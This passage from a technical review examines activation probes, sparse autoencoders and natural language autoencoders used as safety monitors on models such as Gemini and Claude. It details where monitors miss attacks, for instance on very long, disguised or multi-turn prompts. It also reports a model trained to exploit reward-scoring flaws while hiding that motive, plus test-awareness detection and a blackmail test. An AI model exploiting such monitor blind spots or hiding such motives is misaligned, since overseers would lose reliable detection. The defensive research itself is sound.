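where $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is the difference between the class averages, $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference between averages. A smaller one puts less weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. All the probes read the same last-token activations and used the same labels. The best choice of $\lambda$ gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the plain difference gave only 0.60 to 0.89.

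For example, suppose activations have two coordinates. The class averages differ by 1 in both, and the standard deviation within a class is 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. The plain difference weights the coordinates equally and gives an AUROC of 0.56, because the noise in the second coordinate obscures the class difference in the first. Giving the second coordinate a hundredth of the first's weight raises the AUROC to 0.76.

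*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* found that even this advantage depends on the task. Logistic regression, which learns its weights by minimizing error, detected deception and high-stakes situations better than the difference between averages. It detected sycophancy less well, partly because of the data.

Changing the training examples can also improve a probe's accuracy. When McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes on just 32 examples from the same sources as the test data, accuracy rose. With more such examples, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B that had previously done better. The monitored model, the layer and the probe's design had not changed, so the activations must already have contained the information that made the improvement possible.

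Goel and colleagues report a gap that may have a similar cause. Their probe, trained to detect a wrong earlier step, did so almost perfectly but was near chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong as a result. A probe could detect the wrong step perfectly by giving every prompt that contains one the same high score, but identical scores wouldn't rank those prompts by outcome. Training a probe on outcomes would better test whether the activations carry information about them.

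Equal scores can be misleading too, since two monitors with the same AUROC may make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues averaged their probe's score with that of a small language model trained to do the same task. The averaged score beat both, even though the small model alone did worse than the probe.

Researchers can test whether training caused a performance gap between two probes by repeating the comparison with more training examples and tuning each probe equally carefully. If the gap closes, training caused it; otherwise, there is better evidence that the weaker probe's design is limited. Even a remaining gap doesn't show that information is missing from the activations, because the stronger probe extracted it from them.

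### The same probe under different numerical settings

Activations vary slightly between runs, even for the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor may add in a different order when the batch size (the number of prompts it handles at once) changes.

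Khatri measured how batch size and number format affect probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. He trained 768 probes at a batch size of 4, then tested them at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in three number formats: 32-bit, bfloat16 and float16, a 16-bit format more precise than bfloat16 but with a smaller range. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length. In float16 the change was about eight times smaller, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. Some of the error was in directions that a probe would use.

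At the last token of the prompt, the probes' accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Accuracy can hide changes, since a new mistake and a new correct answer cancel out. Khatri therefore also counted how many individual verdicts changed for probes on the final layer, and found that 0.076% did. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of about 200,000 verdicts.

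Probes that read the model's reply were less stable. By the twentieth generated token, accuracy had moved by only 0.31 points, but 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs, mainly because the text itself differed. A tiny numerical difference can reverse a near-tie between two possible next tokens, after which the model continues with different words. In bfloat16, changing the batch size had led to different tokens in 25% of examples by that point. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged at any of the positions Khatri checked, compared with 0.15% where it had not.

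The ranking of examples barely changed, with AUROC shifting by at most 0.0005 on average at any position. Mean pooling on sentiment produced gains of 0.006 to 0.015, though with other models and data. Even so, the comparison suggests that the choice of test examples is a much bigger source of uncertainty than rounding.

Running Gemma in float16 destroyed the information at every layer Khatri recorded except the earliest. Some activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number float16 can represent, and the computation then produced invalid values from which no probe could have recovered anything.

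These tests used two easy tasks and small batches. Khatri expects safety monitors to be more sensitive to rounding, because they work at low false-alarm rates on harder cases, where more examples are near the threshold. An operator can check a monitor by running the same prompts under two serving configurations and counting the verdicts that change. If the monitor reads generated text, rerunning the probe on a saved copy of one reply separates the effect of rounding from the effect of different words.

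## Probes in use on Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic both run activation probes on language models the public uses, and in January 2026 researchers at each company published tests of such probes. Probes face harder conditions in deployment than in most research comparisons. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many users, and some prompts are far longer than those developers can easily train on.

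### Short training prompts, very long test prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes check the input to Gemini, not its reply. Legitimate security work uses much of the same vocabulary as an attack, so the tests include harmless questions about past breaches and requests to check code for weaknesses.

The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks (under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 samples of ordinary traffic, and 41 conversations that turned into attacks over several messages. Every probe read a single layer, halfway through the model. The attention probes first passed each activation through an MLP with two layers of 100 units.

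For the long tests, the researchers took harmless coding requests and added code from public repositories until each prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, with an average above 900,000. They made long attacks in a similar way, putting the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The table shows the results for five of the probes.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
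|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean-pooled | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts added to training | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling-means attention | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |

The two attention probes had the same architecture and differed mainly in their training data. Adding long prompts to that data cut the share of missed attacks from 88% to about 1%, so the activations must have contained the information, and this kind of probe could read it. The first probe failed because the weights it had learned from short prompts didn't work on long ones. The likely cause is dilution, since the extra attention weight that is enough to pick out relevant tokens in a short prompt is too little among 900,000 tokens.

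The table does not support the same conclusion about the mean-pooled probe, because the main results include no version trained on long prompts. Better weights might have helped, or averaging over 900,000 tokens might fail with any weights.

The paper's results show the attention probe missing most attacks in long contexts, although its text says attention probes overtrigger there, which would mean too many false alarms. In the main results, the probe missed 88% of long attacks but only 10% of short ones at the same threshold, so long attacks must have tended to score lower, as dilution would predict. An appendix repeats the tests with thresholds that put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. There too, the probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, and it missed 92% of the long attacks.

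### Averaging within a window

The rolling-means attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, limits the dilution by averaging over ten tokens at a time. With one head, its score is

$$s=\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q\cdot y_j}},$$

where $y_j$ is the MLP's output for token $j$. This is the attention formula applied to each window, followed by a maximum over the windows. Suppose again that a harmful token has an advantage of 5 logits. In a window with nine harmless tokens it receives 94% of the weight, however long the prompt is.

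Taking the maximum brings back the risk of false alarms, because any of about 900,000 windows can trigger a flag. If the windows were independent, a false-alarm rate of 1.23% per prompt would mean about one false alarm per 73 million windows. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads, which takes maxima without averaging first, flagged most of the long harmless prompts. A version with fewer heads flagged only 7.76% of them and missed 0.4% of the attacks.

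The rolling-means probe performed almost as well as the retrained attention probe without any long prompts in its training set. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. In the earlier example with 8,000 coordinates per activation, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt would take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per coordinate. Long prompts still influenced the selected probe, because the researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and then used validation sets that included long prompts to choose the best run and set its threshold.

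The difference between 3.03% and 1.34% may not mean much. The other long-attack percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 231, which would make 3.03% seven missed attacks. The retrained probe's figures don't, so the researchers may have scored it on a different set of prompts, though the paper doesn't say so. A drop from 88% to 1% is far too large for different prompts to explain.

On public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, an ordinary attention probe did as well as the new designs. So the rolling window seems to help probes handle the change in length, rather than read activations better in general.

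### Failures that pooling did not fix

The selected probe still had high error rates on some of the shorter tests. The next table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the text of the same requests.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |
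| Short harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |

It is unclear why the probes miss disguised and multi-turn attacks. Training on long prompts identified the cause for long attacks, but the main results include no equivalent test for these two types. The middle layer may not represent a disguised request as an attack, or it may do so in a form that the probe never learned to recognize. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so a lack of examples plausibly explains some of the failures. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

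The error rates also depend on how an operator weighs false alarms against missed attacks. The researchers chose each threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They had first tried a ratio of 50 to 1, under which the rolling-means design flagged only 0.37% of the long harmless prompts but missed 10% of the long attacks and 70% of the disguised ones. The activations were the same under both ratios, so a high miss rate at one threshold is weak evidence of how much information a probe has lost.

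Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones. The search started from an attention probe and ended with a design close to MultiMax that records the highest and lowest values of each learned feature across the prompt. That design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. Its overall error was statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe.

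Google used these findings in deploying probes on public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, not from live traffic.

### A linear probe on all of Claude's layers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, took a different approach at Anthropic. Their probe looks for exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is linear, but it reads every layer. At each token $t$, it joins the activations from all $L$ layers into one long vector and computes

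$$z_t=W\cdot\big[x_t^{(1)};\,x_t^{(2)};\dots;\,x_t^{(L)}\big]+b.$$

The probe still takes very little compute. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

The probe produces a score after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through. This makes training awkward, because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score there too. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. First, they averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one unusual token could not trigger a flag. Second, they weighted the loss at each token by how harmful the probe thought the exchange was at that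 point:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}.$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score, $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for the label $y$, and the temperature $\tau$ was 1.

For example, suppose the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 4. If the exchange is harmful, the probe has worked correctly, because its score stayed low until the harmful part. Equal weights would still give it a loss of 2.7 nats, while the new weights give 0.02. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm, and the new weights raise the loss from 1.4 to 4.0. The new weights therefore add almost no penalty for low scores on a harmless opening, but they penalize a confident mistake heavily.

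In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, leaving out either change made the probe worse, and leaving out both made it worse still. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than using shorter or longer windows. In use, the probe replaces this window with an exponential moving average, which stores only one number between tokens.

### What the other layers add

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about these weapons from a model. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When the probe used all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. Using fewer layers consistently gave worse results.

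It would be natural to conclude that any single layer has lost some of the information. But under the injectivity theorem, the other layers add no information for an ideal reader. They can add information that a linear probe can use. The difference between two successive layers is exactly what the block between them wrote into the residual stream:

$$w\cdot x^{(\ell+1)}-w\cdot x^{(\ell)}=w\cdot\big(x^{(\ell+1)}-x^{(\ell)}\big).$$

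A linear probe on both layers can compute this difference, which lets it read one block's output separately from what was already in the stream, even if a later block deletes that output. A linear probe on one layer generally can't separate the block's output from the rest of the stream.

The improvement may have other causes. If several layers carry the same signal with different noise, combining them reduces the noise. Different kinds of harmful request may also be easiest to detect at different layers. The layer comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

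Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, note that a probe on selected layers can succeed only if the behavior can be reliably decoded from those layers. If a single-layer probe fails, an operator should therefore try several layers together before concluding that the model doesn't represent the behavior. This might help on Gemini too, since Kramár and colleagues list the lack of an all-layer test as a limitation.

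Reading every layer complicates training because the activations for each example take up many times more space than those from a single layer. Kramár and colleagues read only one layer, and they saved its activations to disk and reused them. The Anthropic team found it faster to recompute activations by running Claude again than to move saved ones in and out of memory.

The Claude tests also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show whether the all-layer probe would have avoided the failures that Gemini's probes had at 900,000 tokens.

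### Linear probes compared with one retrained layer

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), compared linear probes with a more powerful way of reading the same model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts to detect requests for information about biological weapons. They tested the monitors on new prompts, including 2,500 that people had used successfully against another Claude model.

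Two of the study's probes allow an unusually well-controlled comparison of pooling rules, because the researchers trained both in the same way on averaged activations. One probe also averaged the activations when scoring a new prompt. The other scored each token separately and took the highest value of an exponential moving average of those scores. The first did worse than the smallest language model in the study, which costs about 0.6% as much to run as the monitored model. The second did better than a model costing 2% as much, but worse than one costing 9%. Changing the pooling rule after training therefore helped here, whereas it had made the earlier truth and sentiment probes perform worse.

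For a third probe, the researchers added a question to the prompt asking whether the conversation contained harmful biological information, and the probe read the last token. It did about as well as the moving-average probe. The question made the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token, but processing the question took extra computation.

The best low-compute method was a copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier. It performed about as well as a separate language model that used 25% as much compute as the monitored model, and nearly as well as a classifier made by retraining the whole model. The layers below the last were unchanged, so their activations must have contained nearly everything that the fully retrained classifier could use. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain. The late layers had evidently discarded little of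 the information needed to monitor for biological weapons.

The linear probes extracted less than the retrained layer, but this doesn't prove that the nonlinear step caused the difference. The retrained layer had both more capacity and more input, because its attention could use the activations of every token, while the probe with the added question read only one token's. The study did not test the effects of capacity and input separately.

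The retrained layers also did noticeably worse on held-out prompts from the training distribution than fully retrained models with similar test results, so someone choosing a monitor by validation loss would have underrated them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that building on a larger model's representations helped with unfamiliar prompts. They caution that nobody had yet attacked any of these monitors directly, and that a probe might withstand such attacks less well than a separate classifier.

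### Passing suspicious cases to a larger classifier

Both companies combine a probe with a language model that reads the text. In the simplest arrangement, a cascade, the cheap monitor checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the first stage costs $C_1$ per prompt, the second costs $C_2$, and the first passes on a fraction $f$ of harmless traffic, the average cost is

$$C=C_1+f\,C_2.$$

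A moving-average probe takes roughly 0.1% of the compute needed to run the full model, according to the 2025 study. If the probe passed 5% of prompts to a classifier as large as that model, the probe and classifier together would take 5.1%.

The probe can also have a much lower threshold in a cascade, because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic tested a cascade of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment that ran alongside the live system. The all-layer probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then averaged the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe, and flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

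These figures measure how much compute the system uses and how often it refuses, not how many attacks it misses. The classifier doesn't receive exchanges that the probe scores below the threshold, so it can't correct the probe's misses. The refusal rate also doesn't show how many of the 50 refusals were justified.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the 0.05% with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its original system. The research paper has a closer comparison, in which Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic and a cascade that used a small language model instead of a probe refused 0.036%. The version with the probe therefore refused slightly more often than the one with the small model, and its main benefit was that it took about an eighth of the computation.

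Testers also made about 198,000 attempts to break the complete system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The cascade without a probe had five in 569,000 attempts. The rate fell from 0.009 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but these counts are too small to show that the probe made the system more robust. At the rate without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none.

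The evidence that a probe and a text classifier complement each other is stronger. On the 7,000 test exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a Haiku-based classifier than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also worked better than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which makes the results look better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

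Anthropic's explanation is that the probe seems to detect things the external classifier can't, and vice versa. In terms of usable information, the two monitors extract different parts of the exchange's content. The probe can help because the Haiku-based classifier doesn't extract all the relevant information from the text.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. The probe classifies cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and only those in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of queries to Flash gave a lower error rate than sending all of them, although the error bars overlapped. Past the point where the error rate was lowest, sending more queries to Flash raised it, because Flash misclassified some cases that the probe had classified correctly.

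### Probes on newer models

Anthropic extended its probes to cybersecurity with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Cyber Security News reported six new probes that measure activations while the model writes its response, and Fortune (2026) said they were meant to flag potential misuse. Unlike the Gemini probes, which examine only the input, these can respond to what the model has begun to write. Anthropic said it might also block traffic in real time, and acknowledged that this would cause friction for legitimate security researchers. The Gemini tests show why, since even the selected probe flagged 7% of harmless short questions about security.

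A more capable model may justify more false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, says the company chose a wider safety margin for its cyber classifiers because the model had become more capable in this area. The classifiers will therefore still block some benign requests, though Anthropic adjusted them to block fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

An existing probe may also stop working when the model changes. A probe's weights refer to particular directions in one model's activations, and further training can change what those directions represent. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers had usually tested monitors on the model they were built for, and had not systematically checked whether a frozen probe stays reliable after routine updates. The Claude results come from two models, with the layer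 comparison on Sonnet 4 and the traffic figures on Sonnet 4.5. An operator who updates a model should rerun the probe's tests on the new version, including the long and multi-turn ones, before relying on the old threshold.

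## Monitors that translate activations into features or text

A probe reduces an activation to a score, and nobody can rebuild the activation from that score, so an operator can measure what the probe lost only by comparing its output with a label. Other monitors translate the whole activation into a list of active features or a paragraph of English. A second step turns this translation back into an activation, and the distance between the original and rebuilt activations measures what the translation left out. This measurement needs no labels, but it gives no special weight to the parts of the activation that matter for safety.

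### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation $h$, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+b), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a dictionary direction of length 1, $f_i$ is the strength of that feature, and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has coordinates. A typical training loss is

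$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,$$

where the second term penalizes the SAE for using many features at once. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this training does not reward readable features. Someone has to name each feature afterward by looking at the texts where it is strongest, and the name may describe something that only tends to occur alongside the feature.

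The penalty also makes an SAE drop faint features. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular dictionary directions with strengths 3 and 0.4, and $\lambda$ is 1. For a feature of true strength $x$, the loss $(x-f)^2+f$ is lowest at $f=x-0.5$, or at 0 if that is negative, so the SAE does best by recording strengths of 2.5 and 0. The squared error is only about 4% of the activation's squared length, but the second feature is lost. If that feature indicated an attack, a monitor that reads the SAE's features will miss the attack.

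For a linear probe with weights $w$, the loss has a simple form:

$$w\cdot h = w\cdot\hat h + w\cdot(h-\hat h).$$

A linear probe on the features can compute the first term exactly, because $\hat h$ is a weighted sum of features. It can recover the second term only to the extent that the features predict it. The features can still be easier to use than the raw activation, because they have passed through a ReLU and because a probe that uses only a few of them is less able to memorize its training data.

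In practice, this advantage has been small. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on more than 100 datasets, including cases with few examples or noisy labels, where SAEs might be expected to help. Probes on SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Google DeepMind reported a similar result that year for detecting harmful intent. A linear probe on raw activations performed almost perfectly even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, while probes on a small number of SAE features did worse on those prompts.

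### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) represents an activation in English instead of with a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes NLAs built for three Claude models. Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, stops at the layer the activation came from and computes an activation from the description alone.

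If $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ the rebuilt activation, training minimizes the average squared error,

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2.$$

The fraction of variance explained compares this error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the score does not cover any information held in an activation's length.

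An unmodified copy of the model outputs nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. The verbalizer copy is then fine-tuned to produce these guesses from activations, and the reconstructor copy to produce activations from the guesses. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

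Next, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, while the reconstructor continues training on the new descriptions. This reward does not require readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its warm-start style. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish even as the FVE rose. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

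### What a score of 0.7 can hide

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. Suppose one direction carries 1% of the variance and distinguishes attacks from ordinary requests. Losing that direction entirely would account for only a thirtieth of the error, so we can't tell from the score whether the direction was lost or fully preserved.

The general rule follows from the fact that the error along one direction cannot exceed the total error. If a direction carries a share $p$ of the variance, the fraction explained along it is at least

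$$1-\frac{1-\mathrm{FVE}}{p}.$$

At an FVE of 0.7, a direction with half the variance must be at least 40% explained. For a direction with 1% of the variance, the formula gives a lower bound of −29, which guarantees nothing. The FVE would have to exceed 0.99 to guarantee that any of this direction's variance was explained.

A description can also hold far less information than an activation. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries up to 17 bits, as calculated earlier, so a 100-token description holds at most 1,700 bits. The activation in the same calculation can hold 65,536 bits, about 39 times as many. Fluent English would use only a fraction of the 1,700 bits.

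It may seem surprising that so few bits can explain most of the variance. If all 4,096 coordinates varied independently and equally, with normal distributions, a standard result in information theory would require

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{FVE}}$$

bits per coordinate. An FVE of 0.7 would then take about 3,560 bits, and 1,700 bits would allow at most 0.44. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that the NLAs released for four open models write 130 tokens on average, which is at most about 2,300 bits even with a larger vocabulary. One of them, for Gemma-3-27B, still reached 0.71. Real activations must therefore vary much more in some directions than in others, and a short description can score well by covering the largest ones. A rare and faint sign of an attack is unlikely to be among them.

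The FVE can also understate how useful a description is to an operator, who reads the text rather than the rebuilt activation. Three words that mention an attack are useful to the operator even if they barely change the reconstructor's output.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are false statements that read as naturally as the true ones. For example, the description for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about other details.

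An operator can check such claims against the text, but not claims about what the model is planning or suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training raised the FVE.

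They advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other methods. This suits an investigator with time to spend on one conversation, but an automatic monitor that flags any mention of deception in a description would have neither safeguard.

### Edits that changed the model's behavior

Descriptions with many errors can still carry real content, and the most direct evidence comes from editing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written its second line, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's own activation at that token:

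$$h \;\to\; h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z)}{\lVert R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z)\rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended its lines with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled.

A stricter test replaces the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, which removes everything the description omitted. Adding a difference leaves that information in place. Replacement did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently did in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The choice of layer may therefore explain the failure in Opus 4.6.

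The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoided this problem because its edit did not mention any particular answer. A system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and applying the difference at a single token, made odd answers much more common. But the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

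Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection. But they question whether the altered state is a belief about rewards, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, because a stored instruction or a tendency toward certain outputs would respond to the edits in the same way. This distinction matters more for a monitor meant to report what a model intends than for one that only has to detect that something in the prompt is influencing the answer.

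Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relied on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Audits and suspected tests

NLAs have also helped researchers find information that other tools missed. In an auditing game, researchers trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this motive. According to Anthropic, automated investigators without access to the training data discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time with other tools, including an SAE. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

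The result depended on the layer. Text from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while text from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits. The absence of a hidden motive from an NLA's text is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, even when the NLA's FVE is high.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any description mentioned a test. This flagged 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. It also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing tests. Because a single mention is enough to flag a response, the method is sensitive to rare errors.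 If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of falsely mentioning a test, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of responses.

The method can miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model writes it down. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested more often than the NLA descriptions did. Random sampling explains part of this, since the remark took up only a small part of a long response. But the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not mention testing either.

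The flagged rate rose when the researchers steered the model toward thoughts of being tested, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern.

### High scores from false descriptions

The training score might not distinguish a truthful description from a false one. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by changing the warm start. One NLA started from Claude's normal guesses, and another from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text. The table shows both NLAs after the warm start and after reinforcement learning.

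| Warm start | FVE before | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs finished with nearly the same FVE, though one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning improved the normal NLA's score but made it less truthful.

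False statements can carry information if they are false in a consistent way. Suppose a verbalizer describes every text about dogs as a text about baking, and every text about baking as one about tax law. The descriptions contain usable information for a reconstructor that has learned this code, which can recover the topic perfectly, but a human reader would be wrong about the topic every time.

The experiment also suggests a simpler explanation, which is that much of the FVE may come from correctly naming the last token, with the rest of the description adding little. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

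Reinforcement learning can remove a bias from the warm start if the bias doesn't help with reconstruction. When Claude's guesses all ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence from every description within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. But training doesn't reward removing a false statement that helps with reconstruction.

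These tests used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more plausible claims than either of these NLAs, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. This result makes the experiment less worrying for Claude, but is also further evidence that the FVE does not measure truthfulness.

Šekrst and Geld conclude more generally that a description can identify an activation without explaining it, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing what the person does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this difference by using an NLA's own reconstructor to compare descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the description of the right activation above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original description above a copy with one false claim added only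 60.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

That second result comes from 35 comparisons, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so it is consistent with both guessing and a success rate above 70%. The verbalizer generated the "true" descriptions, so they could contain confabulations. Still, the earlier calculation would lead us to expect a weak result, because a single claim may correspond to a direction with very little of the variance.

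### Information that the text does not make obvious

Other experiments suggest that NLA descriptions can be more useful than their errors imply. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They gave the model either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from random points in it. The model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question. Mossing also helped develop NLAs.

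The descriptions may help Qwen3-8B by putting subtle clues, such as an unusual use of articles, into plain words. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an operator who can afford a strong text monitor may gain little from the descriptions for this kind of question.

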